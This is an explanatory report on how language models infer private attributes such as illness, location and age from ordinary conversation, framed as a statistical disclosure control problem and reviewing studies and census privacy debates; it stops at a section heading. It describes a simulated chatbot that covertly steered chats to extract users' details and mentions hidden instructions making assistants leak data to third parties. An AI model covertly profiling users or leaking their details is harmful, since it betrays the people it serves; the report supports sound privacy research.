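# Inferring personal attributes from conversation, treated as a disclosure control problem

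## Disclosure control in official statistics, and how a conversation differs from a survey record

Statistical disclosure control is the set of methods that statistical agencies use to publish data without revealing confidential facts about the people in it. Agencies developed these methods for censuses and surveys, where a reader might work out a neighbour's income or illness from a published table. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, create a similar problem because they can often work out a person's home town, illness or name from a conversation that never mentions it. Statisticians call it attribute disclosure when someone learns a fact about a particular person from released material, and they have spent decades measuring and limiting it. How much of their practice applies to conversation depends on how closely a conversation resembles a survey record.

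### Why agencies protect data

A statistical agency has to publish figures because governments, firms and researchers rely on them, but it also has to keep each person's answers confidential. *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for confidentiality. The first is the principle, set out in the United Nations' rules for official statistics, that individual data must be "strictly confidential and used exclusively for statistical purposes". The second is that the law requires it and agencies promise it to the people they survey. The third is that people answer honestly because they trust the agency, and the figures get worse without that trust.

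*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) points out that legal protection generally covers everything a respondent provides, whether or not it is sensitive.

A glossary from the American Statistical Association defines statistical purposes as describing or analysing groups without identifying their members, as when an economist averages ten thousand incomes. Administrative purposes concern an action that affects a particular person, as when a tax office looks up one household's income.

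### Tables, microdata and their columns

Statistical agencies publish data in two main forms, tables and microdata. Tables give totals, such as the number of unemployed people in a district or the combined turnover of its bakeries. A microdata file has one record per person and one column per variable, such as age, job or income. Researchers like microdata because it allows analyses that nobody planned when the survey went out. It also carries more disclosure risk, since each record describes a single person in detail.

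Deleting the names does not remove that risk. Duncan, Keller-McNulty and Stokes (2001) explain in *Disclosure Risk vs. Data Utility* that anyone can cheaply obtain databases that include names, such as voter rolls and marketing lists, and match them against the nameless file. The columns used for the match, such as age, job and place, are called key variables or quasi-identifiers. They identify someone in combination though not alone. The column the agency wants to protect is the sensitive attribute. In the example file in *A-COMPASS* (2026), a study of anonymity in microdata, age and postal code are the key variables and a household's yearly electricity consumption is the sensitive attribute.

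Elliot, Hundepool and colleagues (2009), in *Glossary on Statistical Disclosure Control*, call the distinction between sensitive variables and key variables "somehow arbitrary". Income is sensitive in some countries and a key variable in others, and in some societies a person's religion is both.

### Identity, attribute and inferential disclosure

Identity disclosure means linking a released record or text to a particular person. Attribute disclosure means learning, or closely estimating, a fact about a particular person from released material. Inferential disclosure, the loosest of the three, means being able to estimate a person's attribute more accurately with the released material than without it. The American Statistical Association takes all three from a 1993 report by a US National Academies panel.

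They can come apart, as a small invented file shows. Suppose it covers all five employees of a clinic.

| Record | Age | Job | Shift | Illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–39 | Nurse | Night | Diabetes |
| 2 | 30–39 | Nurse | Night | Diabetes |
| 3 | 30–39 | Nurse | Night | Diabetes |
| 4 | 50–59 | Porter | Day | Asthma |
| 5 | 50–59 | Porter | Day | None |

An acquaintance of Marta knows that she is a night nurse at the clinic and in her thirties. Three records fit that description, so the acquaintance has only a one-in-three chance of picking out hers. But all three list diabetes, so the acquaintance learns for certain that Marta has it without knowing which record is hers. This is attribute disclosure without identity disclosure, which Elliot and colleagues call "attribution independent of identification". Hundepool and colleagues describe it as a much neglected threat in published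 tables of counts.

More often, a person is identified first, and the attribute is learned afterwards. Hundepool and colleagues give an example from the 2001 UK census, in an area of 184 residents. One table showed only one man aged 85 or over, and a second broke the same residents down by health. Had the tables been published without protection, any neighbour could have learned from them that he was in poor health with a limiting long-term illness.

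The porters are an example of the third kind of disclosure. Someone who knows that Tom is a porter at the clinic learns from the file that he has a one-in-two chance of having asthma. Suppose that about one in ten men of Tom's age has it. This is the baseline, the estimate the person could have made without the file. The file raises that estimate from 10% to 50% but doesn't show whether Tom has asthma. Most agencies do not try to prevent this kind of disclosure, and whether they should is disputed.

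Marta's case also depends on the acquaintance knowing that she is in the file. Surveys usually cover a small sample of the population, which protects respondents. Skinner points out in *Statistical Disclosure Control for Survey Data* that even if 99 of the 100 respondents in some group share an attribute, an outsider cannot be 99% sure that a friend in the group has it, because the friend may not have taken part. Agencies therefore keep the list of respondents secret.

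### Risk against utility, and two ways to mask

Every protection costs something. Skinner writes the problem as an optimisation. Let D be the original data and f a protection method, so that f(D) is what the agency releases. Let R measure the disclosure risk of a release and U its utility, meaning how well it still serves its purpose. The agency then wants the method f that

maximises U[f(D)], subject to R[f(D)] < ε,

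where ε is the highest risk it will accept. Hardly anyone solves this literally. Utility differs from one user to the next, and risk depends on what one assumes about the attacker. Agencies also find it very hard to name any ε other than zero, and for most definitions of risk the only way to reach zero is to publish nothing. Current practice aims lower. According to the UK Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026), producers cannot eliminate the risk entirely and should bring it down to an acceptable level while keeping the data useful.

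Agencies can compare methods on an R-U map, a chart developed by Duncan and colleagues that plots the risk of each candidate release against its utility. One of their maps uses an experiment on 64,998 records from a US housing survey. The experimenters added enough random noise to the records to multiply the variances by 1 + λ², then tried to match 771 unusual households to their altered records. Risk was the share matched correctly, and utility was 1/(1 + λ²), which tracks how precisely a user could still estimate an average.

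As λ² rose from 0.005 to 9, utility fell from nearly 1 to 0.1, while the share of correct matches stayed between 10% and 17%. Duncan and colleagues concluded that raising λ² above about 0.2 added very little protection. An agency must still decide how much risk to accept, but it can use the map to see when more noise would greatly reduce utility and barely reduce risk.

Changing data before release is called masking, and Hundepool and colleagues divide the methods into two families:

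- Methods that reduce detail leave the data true but vaguer. An agency can replace exact ages with ten-year bands, blank out a rare occupation, or release only a sample of the records.
- Methods that add error keep the level of detail but make some of it false. An agency can add random noise to incomes, swap values between similar records, or change some categories at random with known probabilities.

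Agencies can group ages into bands, but, as Duncan and colleagues remark, coarsening gender destroys the variable. Adding error to the data works only if users care about totals and averages, where the errors roughly cancel out. Agencies can also leave the data unchanged and restrict who may see it.

### One message, taken apart

In an invented example, someone types to an AI assistant: "On nights at the hospital again, the tram was late, and with these new tablets I can't skip meals." The message contains several cues, but no personal name, place name or diagnosis. A cue is a word, detail or habit of style that is evidence for an attribute the text does not state.

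| Words | What a reader may conclude | Role |
|---|---|---|
| "On nights at the hospital again" | Works at a hospital, on shifts that include nights | Key variable |
| "the tram was late" | Lives or works in a city with trams | Key variable |
| "these new tablets", "can't skip meals" | Has recently started treatment for some condition, perhaps diabetes | Sensitive attribute |

The guess in the last row relies on the outside knowledge that some diabetes tablets can cause low blood sugar if the patient misses a meal. Other medicines also have to be taken with food, so the guess may be wrong. Experts who redact documents by hand already try to block such inferences, including those from drugs and treatments that point to a disease (Sánchez and Batet, 2017, *Toward sensitive document release with privacy guarantees*).

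The roles can switch, as they do with income and religion. A colleague who has heard about the new tablets could recognise the writer by them, which would make the tablets a key variable.

In the clinic file, the illness column is full, and the attacker has to find the right row or the right group. The message is a single row that the attacker already has, but its illness cell is empty. The attacker has to infer the illness, which language models have made easy.

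### What a conversation lacks

An agency writes its own questionnaire, so it knows from the start which columns could identify people and which are sensitive. Text has no fixed columns, and Sánchez and Batet observe that nobody can sort its contents in advance, because any combination of words, of any size, may disclose something. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark* (TAB), a 2022 collection of documents for testing anonymisation tools, likewise treats the possible types of quasi-identifier as unbounded. US health privacy rules instead list 18 types of detail to remove. Removing them satisfies the law, but the list is far from complete, and the hospital message contains none of the 18.

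A conversation also has no population list to check against. An agency can use a census to count how many people share a combination of age, job and district, or a sample to estimate the number, but nobody keeps a register of hospital workers who ride trams and have just started a course of tablets. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the privacy risk of queries to AI models, avoids this problem by counting only disclosures that official population statistics could measure. That would include a hospital job but probably exclude a tram that ran late this morning, although the late tram could identify one line in one city.

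A message also concerns only one person, while a survey file covers thousands. Several masking methods swap or average values across records, so they cannot work on one record alone. Sánchez and Batet describe two attempts to adapt this idea to documents, but both require a large collection of similar texts and cannot treat a document by itself. The protection of sampling is also lost, because whoever reads the message knows that its writer is in the data.

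A masked survey file is useful if analyses of it come out close to analyses of the original, even when many individual rows are wrong. For example, swapping the illnesses of a nurse and a porter leaves the number of diabetics unchanged. In a conversation with an assistant, such errors can directly affect the reply. If a privacy tool deletes the mention of tablets from the message, or changes it to a new diet, the writer gets worse advice about meals and perhaps dangerous advice. In statisticians' terms, this use is closer to administrative than statistical, because the reply is about one particular person.

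Finally, the recipient may also be the intruder, the statisticians' term for a hypothetical person or system that tries to learn confidential facts from what someone releases. Skinner distinguishes four parties: the respondent, the agency, the user of the data and the intruder. Statisticians recognize that some users may be harmful, and Duncan and colleagues define the "data snooper" as someone with legitimate access. But an agency masks the data before anyone outside receives it, whereas someone who types to a chatbot sends unmasked text straight to a company that needs it to write a reply and could also use it to build a profile. What an intruder knows and wants varies from case to case, and agencies write down their assumptions about this as intruder scenarios.

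### Four places where conversation is exposed

These differences matter more in some settings than in others, so it helps to distinguish the settings where other people can see a message.

The AI provider receives the whole conversation. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, reviewed the large providers' policies and found that all of them now collect consumer conversations unless the user opts out. In September 2025 Anthropic lengthened its retention period from 30 days to five years for users who did not opt out of training. Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default. From May 2025 a US court order obliged OpenAI to preserve consumer chats that users had deleted. Training on conversations can also disclose their contents, since a model can reproduce parts of its training data. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026) describes Lee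 Luda, a Korean chatbot accused of leaking addresses and bank details from the private messages used to train it.

Anyone can read a message posted on a public forum, for as long as copies exist. Only the writer can mask it, and only before posting. Some people publish without meaning to. In 2023, conversations with Google's Bard appeared in search results because of its sharing feature, and Mireshghallah and Li report that public links exposed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok.

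A released set of transcripts comes closest to microdata, because it is a file that covers many people and that a custodian can mask first. Companies and researchers share such sets, usually after removing names and other explicit identifiers. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, tested whether that is enough, using ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Personal information appeared in 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages. After they removed the messages in which users described their own demographics, a language model could still infer country and gender from the rest far better than simple baselines could. It also made systematic mistakes, and classified half of the women as men.

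The last place is the messages that an assistant sends to third parties. Assistants now write emails, fill in forms and query other services for users, and they can pass on more than the task requires. An attacker can also cause this by hiding instructions in a document that the assistant reads. Suppose the hospital worker asks an assistant to order a meal for the middle of the shift. The restaurant needs to know the time and the entrance, but not about the tablets. The assistant's position is roughly that of the statistical agency, because it holds the full record and what it sends out determines what others can learn. This is also among the least studied of the four places. Mireshghallah and Li reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. About 92% dealt with memorised training data or with cryptographic protection for chats. The remaining 8% covered leaks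 by agents, inference of attributes and the gathering of scattered public facts.

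## How a language model infers attributes from ordinary talk, and how often it is right

The illness cell in the hospital message is empty, and a language model can try to fill it without being trained for the task. Someone can paste the message into a prompt and ask what the writer does, where they live and what illness they have. The model answers from general knowledge it picked up in training.

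In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) wrote the prompt that several later studies reuse. It casts the model as an expert investigator playing a guessing game and supplies one person's comments. The model must reason step by step, then give three guesses for each attribute, most likely first. In one example, a commuter complains about a nasty intersection and about "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 answered Melbourne, because drivers there make an unusual turn with that name.

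### From cues to a ranked guess

The model would start from the cues in the hospital message. The night work, the tram, and the tablets taken with meals are obvious cues. The wording is another, because "on nights" and "tablets" are more common in British and Australian English, while Americans more often say "night shift" and "pills".

Next, the model needs facts that are not in the message. Nurses, doctors, porters, cleaners and guards work nights in hospitals, and nurses are the largest group. Only a few British cities have trams. Some diabetes tablets are risky to take without food, and certain painkillers and steroids upset an empty stomach.

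Each cue is weak alone, but together they can narrow the possibilities a lot. Hundreds of cities have trams, and tens of millions of people write British English. The two cues combined narrow the location to Manchester, Sheffield, Edinburgh and a few other British cities, along with Dublin and Melbourne.

The illness shows how the strength of a combined guess depends on the numbers. Suppose that 5 in 100 people who have just started a course of tablets are taking them for diabetes, so the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Suppose also that people on diabetes tablets are eight times as likely as the others to write that they can't skip meals. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

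odds after the cue = odds before × strength of the cue = (1/19) × 8 = 8/19.

Odds of 8 to 19 are a probability of 8/27, or about 30%. That could easily make diabetes the best single guess, although it would still be wrong about 70% of the time. For someone who works nights, the cue multiplies the odds by less than eight, because anyone on an odd schedule has a reason to mention meals. Nothing suggests that a language model carries out this arithmetic, but a reader who weighed the evidence correctly would reach a similar answer.

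Finally, the model ranks its guesses. For the job, it might list nurse, doctor and porter, and for the illness, diabetes, arthritis and asthma. The ranking does not show how likely each guess is, since diabetes could come first with a probability of 30% or 90%.

In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, a 2026 study, people judged attributes that a model had inferred from conversations. The study lists possible faults in such inferences, including combining several weak clues into too strong a claim and mistaking a temporary task for a lasting trait. For example, the hospital writer may be covering a single week of nights.

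Stereotypes are another source of error. A model that has guessed "nurse" may then guess "woman", which is usually right but wrong for male nurses. Zaman and Garimella examined 600 of the explanations their model gave for its guesses about ChatGPT users in four countries. The model tended to assume that people who raised technical topics were men and that people who showed technical skill were Westerners. It also treated good English as a sign that someone was American, and up-to-date interests as a sign that they were young. It got the nationality of about half the Pakistani users wrong, often guessing American or British, and did not correctly identify any user aged 45 or over.

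A model's internal state can hold information about an author's attributes even if the model never writes out its reasoning. In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a predictor estimated the ages of 300 synthetic authors from 0.174% of the running internal state that a Qwen model keeps as it reads. The predictor had no access to the text. Its average error was 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age.

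### Inference is different from memorisation

A language model can infer attributes from text it has never seen, such as a message typed this morning. Memorisation, in which a model repeats parts of its training data, by contrast threatens only people whose details are in that data, and developers can reduce it by changing the data or the training. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* that developers cannot simply remove the ability to infer attributes, because the same reasoning makes the model useful.

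Staab and colleagues checked whether memorisation could explain their results, because their test used old public Reddit comments. They took the 720 longest comments, gave several models the first part of each, and asked them to continue it. They read every continuation that closely resembled the original. The matches were two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses and a few other widely copied passages. The check rules out word-for-word recall for the models they tested, though a model may still have learned something from a comment it cannot recite. They could not run the check on Anthropic's models.

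In a second experiment, Staab and colleagues used US census data instead of comments. They gave GPT-4 individual records for 1,000 foreign-born residents of New York, with one column hidden, and asked it to guess the missing value. GPT-4 guessed place of birth, income and sex almost as well as classifiers trained for each task on about 100,000 such records. An intruder therefore no longer needs a reference file to learn how the key variables relate to the sensitive attribute, because the model already has a rough version of those relationships.

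Of the 1,322 privacy papers that Mireshghallah and Li classified, 48.4% dealt with leaks of training data and 5.8%, or about 77 papers, with inferring attributes. Many of those 77 predate modern chatbots and deal with narrower problems, such as removing clues to a writer's sex from the numerical codes that software uses to represent text. The count covers eight machine learning, language and security conferences, so it misses work published elsewhere, including in human-computer interaction.

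### The Reddit study

Staab and colleagues collected 520 Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. They tested how well nine language models could infer eight attributes from the comments: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, current location, place of birth and income. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Larger models generally did better. The smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% and the largest 66%.

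These figures depend on how the researchers established the correct answers. They read the Reddit profiles themselves, rather than asking the users, and recorded whatever they could work out, with a score from 1 to 5 for how certain they were and another for how hard the inference was. Unlike the models, they could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from. They kept the 1,066 labels with a certainty of at least 3. A second researcher relabelled about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of 246 labels.

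GPT-4 agreed with careful human readers 85.5% of the time. An inference counts as correct even if a comment misled the readers and the model in the same way, and cases where nobody could work out an attribute, such as a person's income, are excluded. The researchers also chose comments from 381 forums likely to contain personal details. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would be right about a random attribute of a random user.

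About a quarter of the original 1,184 labels had the lowest difficulty score and hardly required inference. One example is a student who mentions having a master's degree. On five of the attributes, GPT-4 was usually right even about the harder labels. Its accuracy was 85.0% at the easiest level, 77.9% at the middle level and 69.2% at the hardest, which had only 13 labels.

The savings in time and money are easier to check. Two people spent a week labelling the profiles, working 112 hours in total. GPT-4 processed them in 27.5 minutes for about $20, running eight profiles at once. At $20 an hour, the human work would have cost about $2,250. The model was about 240 times faster and 100 times cheaper, at roughly 4 cents a profile instead of more than $4. This slightly overstates the model's advantage, since the human labellers were also scoring certainty and difficulty. Even so, an intruder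 whose budget once covered a few people could now investigate thousands.

The same researchers simulated a chatbot that chatted pleasantly while secretly steering the conversation towards the user's location, age and sex. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who were told not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2% of the time. No real people took part, so the result is better evidence of how easy such a chatbot is to build than of how people would respond to one.

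### A synthetic benchmark, and tests on newer models

Staab and colleagues did not publish their Reddit data, for privacy reasons. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues built a substitute called SynthPAI, described in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024). They had GPT-4 invent 300 people and write 7,823 comments as those people in simulated forum threads, with instructions to reflect each person's life without stating the attributes. Forty volunteers who tried to tell these comments from real Reddit comments were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance.

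GPT-4 again did best of the 18 models, with 76% accuracy. Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the lower score mainly to the lack of easy cases, since real people sometimes state their age or home town outright. The models ranked in the same order as on real data, which suggests the benchmark is a fair way to compare them.

SynthPAI also allows a check on human readers, because each invented person's true profile is known. The attributes readers inferred from the comments matched the profiles only 83% of the time. If the Reddit labels had the same error rate, about one in six was wrong. Yukhymenko and colleagues then dropped the labels that did not match, so the published benchmark includes only cases where a reader reached the right answer and does not test models on misleading comments. GPT-4 also wrote the comments, so it may be easier for GPT-4 to infer attributes from them because they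 reflect its own associations.

The benchmark became the field's standard because there was little else. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes it as the only public dataset of its kind. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the benchmark's users write fewer and much shorter posts than real Reddit users. *SPARC* (2026) adds that all the main datasets consist of written social media text and none include transcribed speech. *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses real Reddit histories, labelled with the age and sex that users gave in their profile tags, but its experiments ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

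Tests on newer models use different texts and scoring, so they do not show how much better a current model would do on the original Reddit profiles. They do show that accuracy is not always near 85%. Yan and colleagues report around 50% for open-source models on synthetic comments, before applying any defence.

Two tests used real conversations with ChatGPT and compared a model's guesses with what users reported about themselves. Zaman and Garimella ran Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, on the chat histories of 1,057 people. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both wrong guesses and missed cases, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. This is the best evidence from real chats, but it covers only three attributes, and the correct country was always one of four.

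Seki and Tahara (2026), in *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems*, tested a newer model on a wider list of attributes. Fifteen Japanese users asked GPT-5.2 to profile them from their past conversations, then rated each inference from 1 to 6. They rated 72% of the inferences 5 or 6. The model often declined to guess some attributes, such as place of origin (for seven of the 15 users) and gender (for six), but it never declined to describe personality or values. People may accept a flattering or vague description of their personality, so those ratings are weaker evidence than a correct guess of their age would be.

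### Simulated mental health conversations

Unlike the studies above, *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2026) was designed to measure how much a single conversation about a sensitive subject reveals. The researchers drew 240 profiles from the National Health Interview Survey, a representative survey of the US population. They took 80 people from each of the three levels of psychological distress on the Kessler 6 scale, a short questionnaire included in the survey. Each profile had 21 attributes, nine about health (such as diagnoses, counselling and medication) and twelve about matters like age, job and income.

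Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the person in the profile, with instructions to write casually, treat personal information as private and deflect questions that seemed too sensitive. GPT-5.4 played a supportive chatbot and did not see the profile. Each simulated user wrote about 12 messages on average. GPT-5.4 then read each finished conversation and gave up to three ranked guesses for every attribute it found evidence of.

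It found evidence for 2,166 of the 5,040 possible attributes, or 43%. Its first guess was right for 76.5% of those, and one of its three guesses was right for 94.3%. The share of the whole profile that it recovered is the product of the two figures:

- first guess only: 0.430 × 0.765 = 0.33, or about 7 of the 21 attributes
- any of three guesses: 0.430 × 0.943 = 0.41, or about 8.5 of the 21.

The 76.5% therefore applies only to attributes for which the model made a guess, and the model left more than half of the average profile blank. The figure also includes facts the simulated user stated outright, because Wang and colleagues did not separate them from facts the model had to infer.

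In the worst case, the model recovered 15 attributes from a single conversation, 11 of them on the first guess. The 15 attributes described a married 43-year-old woman with a master's degree and a child at home, who worked in a hospital as a health practitioner. She had an anxiety disorder and depression, and had stopped seeing a counsellor within the past year.

Of the 240 conversations, 239 exposed at least one of six sensitive attributes, and 45% exposed all six. The attributes were diagnosed conditions, distress level, past counselling, current counselling, and the severity and frequency of depression. Both figures count an attribute as exposed if any of three guesses was right. This rule is generous because three guesses cover every level of the distress scale and both possible answers to each counselling question. On its first guess alone, GPT-5.4 still correctly identified the person's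 mental health conditions in 222 of the 240 conversations.

A bigger problem is that a model wrote the conversations from the profiles. Wang and colleagues compared these generated conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions. The two sets had nearly the same number of attributes per conversation, 9.03 against 9.11, but the kinds of attributes were quite different, as these shares of conversations show.

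| Attribute | Simulated conversations | Real counselling sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health conditions | 97.5% | 57.5% |
| Severity of depression | 85.8% | 27.4% |
| Age | 47.1% | 87.7% |
| Sex | 25.4% | 85.8% |
| Education | 27.9% | 59.9% |

The simulated users talked about their symptoms far more than real clients did and revealed much less about the rest of their lives. If GPT-5.4 were as accurate on the real sessions as on the simulated ones, it would identify the conditions in about 55% of them (0.575 × 0.949), rather than 92.5%. It would also infer more about who the person was. No one can check this directly because the real transcripts come without profiles. The transcripts also record people talking to a counsellor, and people may tell a chatbot different things.

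The study also does not show how often people have such conversations. Zaman and Hoque (2026) give a rough indication in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They used a language model to sort 179,057 conversations from donated ChatGPT histories, and it labelled 21.3% of them as containing personal health information. Health is therefore a common subject, although most of these conversations are probably less intimate than a simulated counselling session.

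### Which attributes are easy, and whether length or distress matters

The three studies that report accuracy by attribute largely agree on which attributes are easy to infer. The table gives the percentage of first guesses that were right.

| Attribute | Real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 (Staab and colleagues) | Synthetic comments, GPT-4 (Yukhymenko and colleagues) | Simulated conversations, GPT-5.4 (Wang and colleagues) |
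|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8 | 92.8 | 100.0 |
| Place of birth | 92.7 | 88.0 | not tested |
| Relationship status | 91.5 | 79.2 | 93.5 |
| Location | 86.2 | 80.0 | too few cases |
| Age | 78.3 | 69.4 | 86.7 |
| Occupation | 71.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| Education | 67.8 | 73.0 | 58.2 |
| Income | 62.5 | 66.7 | 37.5 (8 cases) |

The number of possible answers explains part of the pattern. Sex had two options in these tests, so random guessing would be right half the time, and a measure of accuracy should correct for that. Correct guesses about location are more impressive because the model had to name a place without a list of options. Education and income are hard partly because their categories are close together. For example, GPT-4 often guessed a low income for people who had no income.

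Among the mental health attributes, the model did best on facts that come up naturally in conversation. When it made a guess, its first guess was right 94.9% of the time for diagnosed conditions and 91.9% for counselling in the past year. It did worst on matters of degree, getting 50.7% right on how often someone felt depressed and 39.6% on how often they had emotional support. A person may make it obvious that they are lonely without giving any clue whether they would answer "sometimes" or "rarely" on a survey.

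Longer conversations reveal more, but only slightly. The correlation between the number of messages and the number of attributes inferred was 0.20 in the simulated conversations and 0.25 in the real counselling sessions, so length accounts for only about 4% to 6% of the variation. Zaman and Garimella likewise found that most of the signal for country and gender was already present in the first 5% of a user's history. Zaman and Hoque counted 427 messages for the median user in that data, so 5% is about 21 messages. The single hospital message is shorter than anything in these tests, so they do not show how much a model could reliably learn from it.

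Distress made no measurable difference to the average share of the profile recovered, counting any of three guesses, which was 39.8% for simulated users with low distress, 41.1% for moderate and 40.7% for serious. This partly answers the objection that a third of the sample had serious distress, a far larger share than in the population, because reweighting the sample would hardly change the average if exposure is the same at every level. But every simulated user, including those with low distress, was told to act as someone going through a difficult period. That instruction may explain the similar results, and real people who are doing well may say much less about their mental health.

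## When a correct guess counts as disclosure

Someone who guesses that a stranger does not have diabetes will usually be right, even without reading the stranger's messages. A correct guess therefore does not by itself show that a message disclosed anything. Statisticians have had a broad definition of disclosure since the 1970s, but they still disagree about how much an intruder must learn for it to count as disclosure, and about whether agencies should try to prevent inferential disclosure.

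### What statisticians count as disclosure

The Swedish statistician Tore Dalenius gave the broad definition in 1977. *Disclosure Risk* (Domingo-Ferrer, 2018) states it in close to its original form, counting any gain in accuracy from a released statistic as disclosure. Tom the porter's rise from 10% to 50% counts, but a rise from 10% to 11% would count too. A finding that night work raises the risk of diabetes would also count, because it changes the best estimate for every night worker, including those who never took part in a survey.

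The Centre for Humanitarian Data, part of the United Nations' humanitarian office, advises data publishers that disclosure control aims to prevent identity and attribute disclosure but not inferential disclosure. *Measuring Risk*, part of an online guide to protecting microdata, explains why. Agencies release microdata so that researchers can draw inferences from it, and these inferences describe groups, so they are "usually poor predictors of individual data values".

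How accurately a person's attributes can be inferred is a factual question, and the answer can change. Language models have guessed these attributes well enough that a publisher can no longer assume such inferences will usually fail.

Shlomo (2018), in *Statistical Disclosure Limitation*, takes the opposite view. She calls inferential disclosure the main risk and treats identity and attribute disclosure as parts of it. Her definition is narrower than Dalenius's because the intruder must learn something new "with a high degree of confidence", so Tom's 50% would probably not qualify.

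Shlomo is concerned because many agencies now let users build their own tables online, and a user can subtract one table from another. If one table covers all the staff of a hospital and another covers the staff under 65, the difference may describe a single employee aged 65 or over. She also points out that a very predictive regression model could harm people who are not in the data. Other statisticians deny that this last case breaches anyone's confidentiality, and the 2020 US census made the disagreement public.

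### The smoker and the surname

For the 2020 census, the US Census Bureau added random noise to its counts to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probability of any output. In *The Impact of the U.S. Census Disclosure Avoidance System on Redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested whether the noise made it harder to predict a voter's race or ethnicity from their surname and address.

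The prediction uses Bayes' rule. It starts from the make-up of the voter's census block, the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes counts, and adjusts it by how common the surname is in each group. Suppose that 10% of a block's residents are Hispanic, and that a certain surname is 50 times as common among Hispanic people as among everyone else. The odds that a resident with that surname is Hispanic are then

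(10/90) × 50 = 50/9, or a probability of about 85%.

Kenny and colleagues ran this method on about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the public voter file includes self-reported race. The method predicted race incorrectly for 15.1% of voters with the original 2010 counts, and for 15.1% and 15.6% with two noisy versions of those counts. They concluded that the new system may not prevent accurate prediction of sensitive attributes.

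Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues (2021), ten specialists in differential privacy and cryptography, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that this was a serious mistake. Their example is Mr S, a 40-year-old smoker. Medical studies have shown that smoking causes cancer, so anyone who learns that Mr S smokes can conclude that he has a higher risk of cancer. But researchers established the link before he was born, without any data about him, so their work cannot have violated his privacy. To conclude otherwise, Bun and colleagues write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack."

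In the census case, the voter's surname and address correspond to the smoking, and the predicted ethnicity corresponds to the cancer risk. Bun and colleagues point out that the prediction changes if the voter moves across the country or takes a new name, because it relies on how names, places and ethnicity are correlated in the population. On this view, the noise worked as intended, protecting each person's answers while leaving the general pattern intact for researchers.

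Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2022), in *The Essential Role of Policy Evaluation for the 2020 Census*, accepted that accurate predictions do not violate differential privacy, but argued that the public may instead care about how likely an intruder is to guess a voter's race correctly, whatever the source of the knowledge. They also quoted a report that the Census Bureau had commissioned, which advised it to focus on inferential disclosure.

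The researchers compared predictions from surnames alone with predictions that also used the protected census counts. Adding the counts reduced the error rate from 40.9% to 15.5%. This comparison exaggerates what the census adds, because about 70% of the voters in the file are White, so guessing "White" every time would be wrong only about 30% of the time. Compared with that simpler rule, the error rate falls by about 15 points instead of 25, which is still a large improvement.

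### Guessing the majority of a census block

A related dispute concerns the experiment that led the Bureau to change its methods. Its staff reconstructed individual records from the published 2010 census tables. They matched these records by address, sex and age to a list of named people to infer each person's race and ethnicity. With an accurate list, about three quarters of the results were right.

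Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, got similar results with almost no effort by assuming that each person belonged to the largest racial and ethnic group in their block. This rule requires only an address, and it works on the census data the Bureau had protected with its new method. It covered 98% of people, compared with 85% for the Bureau's experiment, and was right 75% of the time on average. For 11% of people it was almost certain to be right, mostly because everyone in their block belonged to the same group.

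Francis called this a "non-attack" because the Bureau publishes block counts so that people can learn which groups live where. In his view, the Bureau had counted such ordinary inferences as successes for its attack and had not shown a meaningful threat to privacy.

Abowd, Adams and colleagues at the Bureau replied in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). They agreed that a confident inference is not in itself a breach. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of residents identified as White in the 2020 census, so anyone can guess the race of a resident called Jane Doe with 96.7% confidence. The guess would be just as good if Jane had never returned her form. They therefore count an inference as disclosure only if an intruder could not have made it with that person's record left out, a test they call "leave-one-out".

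The test explains why the overall averages looked so similar. With accurate names, addresses, sex and age, the Bureau's attack was right 77.9% of the time, and guessing the majority was right 76.6% of the time. But in a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, guessing the majority would be right about the nine and wrong about the tenth, the only resident the attack could harm.

Abowd and colleagues looked separately at people like the tenth resident, whose race and ethnicity differed from the majority's in their block and whose combination of sex and age was unique there. The blocks that were reconstructed exactly contained 3.4 million such people. The attack inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy, while guessing the majority's race and ethnicity was wrong for all of them.

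This is a good answer to Francis on the 2010 data, although it comes from the agency whose decision he was criticising. The agency also concedes his main point, that a success rate means little until someone subtracts what an intruder could have guessed anyway.

### Whether the smoker argument covers conversation

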